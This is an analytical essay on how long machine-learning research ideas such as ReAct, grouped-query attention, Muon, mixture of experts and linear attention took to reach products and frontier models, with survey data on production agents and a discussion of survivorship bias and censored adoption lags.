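The best evidence on working agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in pilots with users, and the main results cover only these. All questions were optional, so many of the percentages are based on fewer answers.

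These agents were much less independent than AutoGPT was supposed to be. Among the 60 systems with data, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five, while research prototypes ran for much longer. The short runs fit the calculation above, since a person who checks the work every few steps can catch an error before it spoils the rest of the task.

Teams in 16 of the 20 interviews had set the order of the work in advance. One healthcare agent always looks up the patient's insurance coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic checks on the results.

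Fourteen of the 20 teams used existing models without further training. They found training expensive, and they would have had to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. A new model could also break existing prompts, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one because the change disrupted a system they had tuned to the old model's behavior. Launch dates don't reflect this extra work.

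People also did most of the checking. Human review was part of the evaluation for 74% of the systems whose developers answered that question, and 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks. Coding agents are easier to check because developers can see whether the program compiles and passes its tests. When an AI agent handles insurance, a mistake may not be discovered until the insurer refuses to pay.

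Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own contacts and events connected with Berkeley, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The survey also counts only deployed agents, so it can't show how many failed to reach deployment. The measure "steps before a person intervenes" mixes two kinds of system, because a chatbot that makes three calls and then waits for the next question gets a low count even if it could have made 50.

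The step limits may well be higher now, because models have improved a lot since November 2025. Newer evidence is mostly about the amount of use. *Giving AI Agents Memory That Learns* (Broekhuizen, 2026) appears alongside LangChain's own figures from March 2026, which report more than a million users of its open-source software and over a billion total downloads. Downloads can far exceed users, because a company's servers may download a package again each time they rebuild a program. Neither figure gives the share of organisations that use agents, which is needed to date when their use became common.

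The loop has also changed form as it spread, and ReAct's original text format has gone out of use. LangChain's *ReActChain* page lists its original code for the paper as deprecated. Yet Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, describes the tool-calling loop as "now synonymous with 'agents'". One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had written its own version of ReAct because the loop was simple enough not to need a package.

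### Whether companies followed the papers

The public record points more towards OpenAI's earlier work than ReAct as the source of function calling, although OpenAI may have read the paper and built the feature in the eight months between them. In its plugins announcement, OpenAI credits its own WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite, Blender Bot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA 2 as motivation for its browser. The announcement's contributors include Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman, who all worked on WebGPT.

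ReAct may still have had an influence. OpenAI also mentioned that many developers were "experimenting with similar ideas", and by then some of those developers were using ReAct through LangChain. In an announcement for customers, a company has little reason to list every paper its engineers read.

LangChain most clearly followed ReAct, since Chase linked to the paper and copied the names of its actions. But Chase recalls starting the package after noticing common patterns in what people at meetups were building. It hardly makes sense to ask whether Google followed the paper, because Yao did the work during an internship there, so the idea was already inside the company when the preprint appeared. Yao also described the work on Google's research blog in November 2022.

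OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Google also arrived at tool calling at nearly the same time, publishing versions between December 2021 and May 2022. Their methods differ enough that simple copying is unlikely. All three were responding to the same weaknesses. Models of that period couldn't look up recent facts or do long arithmetic, and cheap software that could do both already existed.

Dated internal records would be the best evidence. If OpenAI had started training models to call functions before October 2022, ReAct can't have been the reason it started. Shared distinctive details, such as an unusual prompt, a particular set of commands or an arbitrary setting, can also help. Function calling shares no such details with ReAct. Its structured requests look like ordinary software, and engineers could easily have designed them without reading any of these papers.

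If OpenAI would have released function calling in June 2023 even without ReAct, the eight months between them are a coincidence and a poor guide to how quickly companies adopt published work. The 18 months from WebGPT to function calling are more informative, because OpenAI developed both and named WebGPT as a motivation for its tools. But that interval shows how long OpenAI took to turn its own research into a feature, and a good preprint from an outside group might take longer to reach a product.

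## How old the components of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were

Three histories are too few to tell whether a lag of two years is typical. The makers of open-weight models often publish long reports on how they built them, so anyone can list the ideas in a model and work out how old each was when the model used it. These component ages are easier to collect than adoption lags, but they can be much longer.

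The most useful list is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It dates 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, both among the best open models when they came out in 2024. Barnett wanted to estimate how much computing power researchers had used to develop such innovations, so he included what the developers implemented, even if few papers cite it. He also included ideas that only "inspired" a change, if the developers cited them. He went through the reports on both models and their predecessors, two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V2.

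The innovations range from the layout of the network to ways of removing duplicate text and splitting the training across thousands of chips. The list leaves out closed models and later stages of training. It could also wrongly attribute to Llama 3 an idea that only the first Llama used, and some of the oldest components are probably missing because developers seldom cite what every model already has.

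### From dates to ages

The paper doesn't work out how old the innovations were, but its appendix has the dates. The ages and medians below are new calculations from those dates, using

*component age* = *date of the model's report* − *date of the idea*

with July 23, 2024 for Llama 3 and December 27, 2024 for DeepSeek-V3. These are ten of the 36 components, with ages in years and a dash where the list doesn't credit the model with the idea:

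| Component | What it does | Date | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | Divides work among groups of threads on a chip | Feb 2014 | – | 10.9 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | Aug 2015 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Transformer | Overall layout of the network | Jun 2017 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| AdamW | Decides how training changes each parameter | Nov 2017 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers inside a layer | Feb 2020 | 4.4 | – |
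| Rotary position embedding | Encodes where each token is in the text | Feb 2021 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| LLM.int8() | Runs a model with 8-bit numbers | Aug 2022 | – | 2.4 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the model reads earlier text | May 2023 | 1.2 | – |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory by compressing what the model stores | May 2024 | – | 0.6 |
| Load balancing without an extra loss | Spreads work evenly across parts of the model | Aug 2024 | – | 0.3 |

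Llama 3 has 24 of the components and DeepSeek-V3 has 17; five are in both. The median age of Llama 3's components is 3.4 years, halfway between the ages of rotary position embedding (3.47) and a 2021 scheme for splitting up training (3.29). The median for DeepSeek-V3's components is 2.4 years, the age of LLM.int8().

Removing any one component would move Llama 3's median age by only about a month. DeepSeek-V3's median is less stable because the next component younger than LLM.int8(), its median component, is only 1.2 years old. Removing one older component, such as warp specialisation, would therefore lower the median to 1.8 years.

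DeepSeek-V3's components were newer overall than Llama 3's, mainly because DeepSeek added recent ideas of its own. Five of the 17 components came from DeepSeek, and their median age was 0.5 years. The other 12 had a median age of 3.2 years, close to Llama 3's overall median.

The half-year figure also partly reflects how companies publish. DeepSeek first described its version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, in the DeepSeek-V3 report, so that version's age is zero, no matter how long DeepSeek's engineers had been working on it. The list also contains an outside paper on multi-token prediction from April 2024, so the same general idea appears at both 0 and 0.7 years.

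A component's age can depend even more on how broadly the idea is defined. The list dates DeepSeekMoE, a kind of mixture-of-experts layer, to January 2024. Such a layer contains many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts layer for language models in January 2017, and counting from then would make this component almost eight years old instead of one.

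### Why an old component can have a short lag

A component's age grows with every new model that uses it, while its adoption lag stays fixed once the idea has been adopted:

*component age* = *adoption lag* + *time since adoption*

SwiGLU dates from February 2020. Google's PaLM used it in April 2022, so it took at most 2.1 years to reach a large language model. Llama 3 came out 2.3 years after PaLM, when SwiGLU was 4.4 years old. The June report on DeepSeek's next major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows SwiGLU still in use at 6.3 years old, though DeepSeek's engineers recommend replacing it with a function that takes less computation. Its use in these later models adds no information about how long it took to be adopted.

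The Transformer was over seven years old in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it in 2018, about a year after the paper appeared.

The median age of Llama 3's components, 3.4 years, is an upper limit on the median time they took to reach a leading model, because an idea's first use in such a model can't be later than its use in Llama 3. Many of the components probably took far less time. This limit applies only to ideas that succeeded, since the list contains no others.

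Grouped-query attention took only about eight weeks to get from preprint to a released model. When a Transformer processes a token, parts called attention heads look back over the earlier text. Each head normally stores its own numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set, so four heads in two groups need half the storage. The preprint came out on May 22, 2023, and Meta released Llama 2, with grouped-query attention in its largest version, that July.

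Eight weeks is hardly enough time to choose a design, train a large model and release it, so Meta may have started before the preprint appeared. It could also build on an older idea, multi-query attention, published in 2019, in which all the heads share a single set of keys and values. Llama 2 came out more than three and a half years after that paper.

### Checking a "fastest deploy ever"

gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* (2026) is a dataset that tries to measure adoption lags directly. For each technique it gives one original paper and the products that used it. It names as the "fastest deploy ever" the appearance of YaRN, a way to make models handle longer texts, in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick after 583 days.

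Grouped-query attention reached Llama 2 in about a tenth of the 583 days. The Atlas lists the technique and gives the same month for it, May 2023, so a disagreement about the start date can't explain why it left out this pair. It also lists retrieval-augmented generation, which OpenAI offered to developers in a simple form after roughly 300 days. The 583 days are at best the shortest lag among the pairs of techniques and products in the Atlas.

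The slowest case is mixture of experts, which was nine years old when it appeared in Kimi K2.6. That figure is the component's age in that model, and it is longer than the idea took to reach a released model. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) mentions that the French company Mistral had released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2023.

The Atlas is more useful for checking when techniques began, although its dates can differ from those in other lists. It dates rotary position embedding to April 2021, two months later than Barnett does. Using the later date would lower Llama 3's median component age from 3.4 years to 3.3.

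### An earlier record from Epoch AI

An older dataset shows how widely ideas spread after their first use. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) of Epoch AI took innovations from a survey of the field, traced each to its earliest paper, and recorded which of ten language models used it. These ten had the most training compute of the language models publicly documented by June 2023, and included PaLM, the first Llama, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

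The main list has 26 innovations that came at least partly from companies, including chain-of-thought and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). Google's 14 innovations were adopted 55 times, OpenAI's five 19 times and Meta's three 13 times. On average, each of these innovations was in about four of the ten models, below the half needed to count as common use.

That average is hard to interpret because some of the innovations are alternatives to each other. The list contains four ways to encode the position of a token, and a model normally needs only one. The average also leaves out failures, because the list includes only ideas that appeared in at least one of the models.

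Cottier and colleagues say the ideas were hard to date. They left out weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, because its history could be traced back to a method from 1943. For pre-normalisation, a change to where a network rescales its numbers, they found two variants and conflicting credits in later papers, so they dated it from its earliest known use in a Transformer. They call their choice of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat the results with particular caution.

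GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also had to be excluded because their developers had published too little about how the models worked. These were some of the most important models of the time, so even in 2023 the record lacked many of the most advanced systems.

### Muon and the problem of scale

More recent model reports make it possible to measure how long some ideas took to get from publication to use in a particular model. One of the clearest cases is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns training errors into changes to the parameters. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented it on a website instead of in a preprint, so a dataset that accepts only papers would miss its first publication.

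An optimiser's changes to a layer form a matrix, which can be written as

*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon approximately replaces this with *U* *V*ᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes all the strengths about equal. If one direction has a strength of 100 and another has 1, both end up near 1, so the first no longer drowns out the second.

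The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon in its Moonlight model and found that models learned substantially more with Muon than with AdamW from the same amount of data. According to Raschka, nobody had shown Muon working in models above 16 billion parameters. Moonshot wanted to train a model with a trillion. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a trial with 53 billion parameters in which the scores that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one quickly rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run.

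The standard fixes were not good enough or didn't fit the model's design, so Moonshot invented one called QK-Clip. After each update, it compares the largest score *S* in each attention head with a limit *τ* and calculates

*γ* = min(1, *τ* / *S*)

Kimi K2 used a limit of 100, so if the largest score is 400, *γ* is 0.25. The two sets of weights whose product gives the score are then mostly multiplied by √0.25 = 0.5, which reduces the score to 100. With this fix, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error.

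Kimi made the model free to use on web and mobile on the day it came out in July 2025, which meets the test for a first product. Muon's lag was between 6 and 18 months, depending on which date in 2024 is used as the start. Part of that time went into solving a problem that hadn't appeared in small experiments.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4 in 2026 and kept AdamW for a few parts of the model. It didn't need QK-Clip, because the model's attention layers allowed a simpler way to control the attention scores. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

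### Hyper-connections and sparse attention in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V4 also contains an idea that failed at scale until DeepSeek changed it. A Transformer has residual connections, which carry numbers past each layer and add them to its output. Hyper-connections widen this path into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them:

*X*ₗ₊₁ = *B*ₗ *X*ₗ + *C*ₗ *F*ₗ(*A*ₗ *X*ₗ)

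Here *X*ₗ holds the streams before layer *l*, *F*ₗ is the layer, *A*ₗ selects its input, *C*ₗ distributes its output, and *B*ₗ mixes the streams that bypass it. If each *B*ₗ makes the values in the streams 10% larger, they grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek found that training with hyper-connections often became numerically unstable in models with many layers.

DeepSeek's version allows no negative entries in *B*ₗ and makes every row and column add up to 1. If two streams carry the values 10 and 2, and each new stream takes 70% of its own old value and 30% of the other's, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. This mixing can't make the values grow out of control, however many layers the model has. DeepSeek enforces the rule by alternately rescaling the columns and rows, 20 times.

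DeepSeek-V4's report, which appeared in June 2026, cites the paper on this version as a 2026 publication, so the lag was about six months or less. The lag from the original hyper-connections paper was longer. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had described a revised version that moves less data through memory.

DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention in 2025 with a model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so there was no measurable lag. The model quickly scores every earlier token and attends only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V4 first compresses groups of tokens into single entries and then selects among those. With a million tokens of text, its larger version needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek-V3.2. But Cottier and colleagues trace sparse attention in general to a 2019 paper, and at least one of the ten models they studied used a form of it by 2023.

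DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also used an outside idea that took longer to adopt. To process long inputs more efficiently, its developers adapted YOCO, a design in which the upper half of a model reuses what the lower half has stored. YOCO had been published in 2024, roughly two years earlier. The model also included two DeepSeek inventions published earlier in 2026, a memory module called Engram and a faster way of generating text called DSpark. DSpark replaced multi-token prediction, which the developers left out of the main training run less than two years after DeepSeek-V3 had adopted it.

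### Mamba and the return of linear attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. However, the summary can lose details that the model needs later.

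Mamba, the best-known state-space design, was published in December 2023. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, has many layers of the newer Mamba-2 type and only a few attention layers. The two years between them are again a component age, since other companies had released such hybrids earlier. AI21 Labs released Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention, in March 2024, about four months after the Mamba preprint.

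In August 2024 AI21 Labs released Jamba 1.5 Large, a hybrid with 398 billion parameters. Mamba therefore took about four months to get from preprint to a first open model and about nine to reach one of this size. Nvidia scaled up its own hybrids later, releasing the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026. By October, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) had cited a report on the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra.

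Linear attention has an older and less successful history. Raschka recalls many papers on it from around 2020, but says that it made models less accurate and that no leading open model used any of the early variants. The Chinese company MiniMax tried a new variant in its M1 model in June 2025, then went back to full attention in M2. Its developers said linear attention had worked on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and long conversations. Anyone tracking adoption would have to check both models to see that MiniMax adopted the idea and then dropped it.

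Other companies continued to release models with linear attention. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Moonshot followed in October with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that used its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi (2026) describes Moonshot's next flagship, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, as built on Kimi Delta Attention and on Attention Residuals, which change how information moves between layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the release date as July 16, 2026.

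Small experiments would probably not have settled whether linear attention was ready. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a paper from a course at ETH Zurich, reports that a network with one of the newer linear designs had a slightly lower prediction error than one with ordinary attention (2.710 against 2.724). But MiniMax's problems appeared in reasoning and long conversations, and such problems can easily fail to show up in an average prediction error.

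These are the clearest lags between a dated idea and a particular model:

| Idea | Published | Model | Lag in months | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, Jul 2023 | 2 | Another company |
| Multi-token prediction | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 8 | Another company |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 14 | Another company |
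| Muon | 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 6 to 18 | Outside researchers |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 9 | Same company |
| Attention Residuals | Mar 2026 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 4 | Same company |

All six lags are shorter than the 29 months from STaR to o1-preview, but they were not chosen at random. Most come from reports that highlight what is new in a model, so fast adoptions are easier to find than slow ones. Each lag is also measured to one particular model, and another model may have used the idea earlier.

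Very little of this evidence comes from closed models. One exception is Grok 2.5, xAI's flagship in 2024, whose parameters the company released in 2025. Raschka found that it had a fairly standard design with eight large experts per layer, which was old-fashioned by then, while DeepSeek-V3 had 256 smaller ones. At least one closed flagship therefore used older ideas than the best open models of about the same time.

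## Ideas that were never adopted and how they change the base rate

Chain-of-thought, retrieval-augmented generation and ReAct are famous largely because companies adopted them. Estimating lags or success rates only from such ideas introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out the ideas that companies never adopted. Lists of model components have the same problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, for example, covers only innovations that developers implemented.

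Suppose a reader in October 2022 had picked ReAct and nine other preprints that looked just as promising, and no company ever used the other nine. ReAct's 19-month lag from preprint to developer feature would still be correct, but it would be a poor forecast for a preprint drawn at random from the ten, because nine would have no lag to measure.

### The chance of adoption and the lag

A forecast has to combine the chance that anyone ever adopts an idea with the lag if somebody does:

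*P*(adopted within *t*) = *P*(ever adopted) × *P*(lag ≤ *t* | adopted)

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) gives the best count that includes unadopted ideas. It covers methods for training language models with reinforcement learning, which most developers get through a framework, a shared package of training code. Pan screened papers from January 2025 to June 2026, found 1,598 that proposed a general training method, and searched the code history of seven open-source frameworks for those methods. By October 2026, 37 of them (2.3%) had reached at least one framework. Seven were in three or more, and one was on by default.

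The methods that reached a framework did so a median of 30 days after their first public version. A new method has a 2.3% chance of reaching one at all, so its chance of doing so within a month is 0.023 × 0.5, or about 1%. Somebody who knew only the median might estimate 50%.

The chance of adoption has also been falling. The number of new methods per quarter rose from 72 in early 2025 to 386 in early 2026, but the number that reached a framework within 180 days stayed between five and seven, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. A base rate from early 2025 would have been about five times too high a year later.

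Of the 1,561 methods that the frameworks did not adopt, 96% never came up in their public discussions, and maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12. Non-adoption is weak evidence that a method doesn't work, because usually nobody publicly asked for it.

Being included in a framework is also different from being used in a product. A framework can include a method that hardly anyone uses, and a company can use a method in its private code. Of the 13 reports on large open-weight models that Pan read, only four named one of the seven frameworks. The 2.3% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of methods that reach frontier models.

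### Transformer changes that failed a second test

Some ideas fail because they don't work outside the paper that proposed them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) noticed that few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer had been widely adopted. They rebuilt dozens of these changes in one codebase, kept the other settings fixed, and compared each with a plain Transformer of 223 million parameters.

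Their results list 51 variants, of which 15 finished the initial training with a lower prediction error than the plain model. These are some of the results:

| Variant | Final prediction error | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (a kind of mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 3.20 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to rescale numbers between layers) | 1.821 | 3.68 |
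| Plain Transformer | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Universal Transformer (reuses one layer repeatedly) | 2.053 | 0.88 |

Fifteen out of 51 is at best a rough success rate for ideas, because some variants only changed the number of layers, several were versions of the same activation function, and some of the gains were tiny. The test was still a useful filter. Most of the 15 never became standard, but they include SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which Llama 3 uses, and mixture of experts, which DeepSeek-V3 uses.

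Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or unsuitable settings could explain the other variants' results. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, but only two improved on their first attempt, and neither matched the plain model.

"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" suggests that the most likely explanation for its results is that many improvements depend on details of the code in which they were first tested. Mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, which did improve performance, fit this explanation. Both were developed in the codebase used for the test, so the comparison may have favored them.

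An architecture's advantage at small scale can also disappear at large scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Evolved Transformer scored 66.2 to the plain Transformer's 65.3 at the small size, but 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest. The plain Transformer gained the most from scale, though it wasn't always the best at a given size. From the base to the large version, prediction error fell by only 2.7% for Performer, an early form of linear attention, compared with 8.4% for the plain Transformer.

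Those models are small by current standards, and researchers have since proposed new changes. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 of the newer changes in a 1.2-billion-parameter model and scored them on 12 sets of tasks. Six seemed to help. But with 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. When the researchers corrected for this, two changes were left, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

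"Two out of 19" is probably too pessimistic. Seven of the changes that scored above the baseline at the smaller size, whether or not the difference was significant, also completed training at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so a poor baseline run could have exaggerated all seven gains. But random variation at the smaller size was only about 0.2 points, so that run would have had to be very unlucky to explain gains this large.

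The ideas that failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests are an even worse guide to what companies will use. Attention Residuals lowered the model's score by about 6 points at both sizes, and hyper-connections lowered it at 1.2 billion parameters and made training break down at 3 billion. Yet DeepSeek-V4 uses a modified form of hyper-connections, and Kimi K3, released two months after the Tencent paper, uses Attention Residuals. Zhao and colleagues used a single recipe to make the comparison fair, but a company can change the recipe to suit an idea. They also left out part of the hyper-connections design because their shared code didn't support it, and they acknowledged that some of the failed ideas might become useful in much larger models.

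Optimisers have a similar history. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred and tested the 15 most popular on eight fairly small problems. None consistently beat Adam, which was already well established. The optimisers they didn't test accounted for less than 4% of optimiser mentions in paper titles and abstracts in 2020, so most published optimisers had hardly any influence even on other researchers.

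*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers for training language models. It found that many reported advantages over AdamW, a variant of Adam, came from tuning AdamW badly, and that even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. Even a small saving can be worthwhile in an expensive training run, and Moonshot and DeepSeek both moved to Muon, a newer optimiser.

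### Tree of Thoughts

A new prompt is very easy to try, so developers could have adopted dozens of prompting methods. *The Prompt Report* (2024) surveyed the research and found that only a small subset of techniques was in common use. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) puts the total number of techniques at 58. However, *The Prompt Report* measured use by citations in other papers on prompting, which is poor evidence of what industry uses.

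Prompts in real programs are better evidence. For *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected 61,448 different prompts from open-source Python code. A large majority did not fit neatly into the categories researchers had proposed for good prompts. Many began with a phrase such as "Act as a".

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) is one of the best-known methods that didn't become a default. It appeared seven months after ReAct and had the same lead author. The method extends chain-of-thought, which follows one line of reasoning, by having the model propose several possible next steps and rate each one, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A search program then continues from the promising steps and goes back when a branch fails.

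One test was to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so a good rating step would drop that branch early.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that Tree of Thoughts did significantly better than chain-of-thought on this game, creative writing and small crosswords, but that it takes a lot of computation. Suppose the model proposes three next steps from each position, rates them all and keeps the best two overall, with one call per proposal or rating. Three rounds then take 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 calls, while chain-of-thought takes one.

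People still teach Tree of Thoughts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it a formal definition and a worked example. Evidence that companies use it is much harder to find. *ECO* (2025) describes a Google system that rewrites code to run more efficiently in its data centres. Its engineers choose from a library of four kinds of prompt: with examples, without examples, chain-of-thought and ReAct. The library does not include Tree of Thoughts. One system is weak evidence, but no major provider is known to offer the method as a developer feature or to run it by default.

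That makes it a censored case, an idea not yet adopted when the data end, with a lag of more than 42 months as of December 2026. If the idea is defined more broadly as exploring alternatives and abandoning bad ones, o1 may already have adopted it, since reasoning models can try an approach and backtrack when it fails, all in one chain of text. The method remains unadopted if the definition requires a separate program to run the search.

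### How to count ideas that are still waiting

Leaving out censored cases, the ideas still unadopted when the data end, makes average adoption look too fast because slow ideas are more likely to be among them. Counting their current age as their lag also understates it, because the true lag must be longer. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, instead includes each idea until it is adopted or the data end.

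Take five invented ideas. Companies adopted three of them after 6, 14 and 30 months. The other two are unadopted at ages of 24 and 48 months. At each adoption, the estimate multiplies the share still unadopted by the fraction of waiting ideas that nobody adopted at that age:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of ideas still under observation and unadopted just before age *i*, *d*ᵢ is the number adopted at that age, and the product runs over every age up to *t* at which an idea was adopted.

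| Age in months | Event | Ideas waiting just before | Share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Adoption | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 14 | Adoption | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 24 | Data end for one idea | 3 | 0.6 |
| 30 | Adoption | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 48 | Data end for the last idea | 1 | 0.3 |

The median lag is 30 months, the point at which the share of ideas not yet adopted first drops to half or less. The three adopted ideas alone have a median of 14 months. Treating the two unadopted ideas as if companies had adopted them at their present ages would give a median of 24 months.

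The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 rests on only two ideas, so a real study would need many more. The method also assumes that ideas with short records have the same prospects as those with long ones, which isn't true in Pan's data. Methods from 2026 did worse in their first 180 days than methods from early 2025. The later part of a curve for both groups together would come from the older, more successful papers, which would make the newer ones look too promising.

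When most ideas are never adopted, the median time to adoption may not exist. Of the 1,155 methods that Pan could follow for at least 180 days, 30 reached a framework in that time. The share not yet adopted may level off far above one half. In that case, reporting the share adopted by a given age, such as 2.6% after 180 days, is more useful than giving a typical lag.

### Mixture of experts as a late success

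An idea that has not been widely adopted after several years may still be adopted later. Google researchers published a paper on mixture of experts in January 2017. By 2021 they had used the approach in a research model with more than a trillion parameters, but it was not yet a normal part of leading language models. Mistral's Mixtral, released in December 2023, made it popular among open models almost seven years after the paper. Companies with closed models may have used it earlier without saying so.

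Mixture of experts is now close to universal in large open models. Pan's sample has 13 models, all with at least 100 billion parameters and reports from January 2025 to June 2026, and 12 of them use it.

If a study of the 2017 papers had ended in January 2022, it would have found this one unadopted after 60 months. It would have been correct to record the time to adoption as "more than 60 months", which would have stayed true, rather than as "never adopted".

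The tests available at the time gave conflicting results on mixture-of-experts designs. In the 2021 comparison by Narang and colleagues, the two such designs had the lowest prediction errors of all 51 variants, with almost no extra computation per step. In the 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues, the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 29.6 billion parameters, did worse than the version with 3.9 billion. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to rely on that result because they had scaled up the largest version poorly. Readers who ignored the warning would have rejected the design shortly before it became dominant.

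Linear attention also recovered from a bad result. Four years after Performer failed to scale in the tests by Tay and colleagues, Moonshot built Kimi K3 on a much newer variant of linear attention. Pan's methods have had between four and 21 months to be adopted, so 2.3% is only the share adopted to date, and some of the remaining papers may still be useful in 2030.

### Choosing a fair sample

Estimating the chance of adoption requires choosing the ideas before knowing what happened to them. All published papers would be a fair sample, but most of them would be work that nobody expected to reach a product. One shortcut is to take every paper above some number of citations a year after posting, since these looked important early on.

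However, citations partly result from adoption. GSPO, one of the methods in Pan's data, was added to its first framework three days after its preprint appeared, so nearly all its citations came later, and many of the researchers who cited it may have learned of it from the framework. ReAct was in LangChain within weeks of its preprint, and OpenAI released function calling less than a year after the paper appeared.

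Selecting papers by a citation threshold could greatly overstate the adoption rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, companies adopt the ideas from 10 in the first year. If the threshold selects eight of those 10 and 12 of the other 90, the sample has 20 papers and an adoption rate of 40%, while the true rate is 10%.

Counting citations three months after a preprint appears would help. The study would drop any idea already adopted by then and measure time to adoption from that point. This would suit products that take years to arrive, and it matches the position of a forecaster looking at a preprint that is already attracting attention. But it would be useless for training frameworks, where more than half of the successes come within three months.

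Stricter thresholds can make the problem worse. By Pan's account, scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, normally requires a new algorithm to be at least three years old, have at least 200 citations and be widely used. That rule is sensible for a library with limited staff, but a researcher who used it to choose a sample would select ideas that had already succeeded elsewhere.

Checking where a citation appears in a paper can filter out some of the polite mentions. In *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) searched the methodology and experiment sections of 122,446 papers for named methods, and traced 5,118 of those methods to their origins. Citations in these sections are more likely to reflect use. But the list includes only methods with more than one such citation, so it leaves out ideas that nobody picked up.

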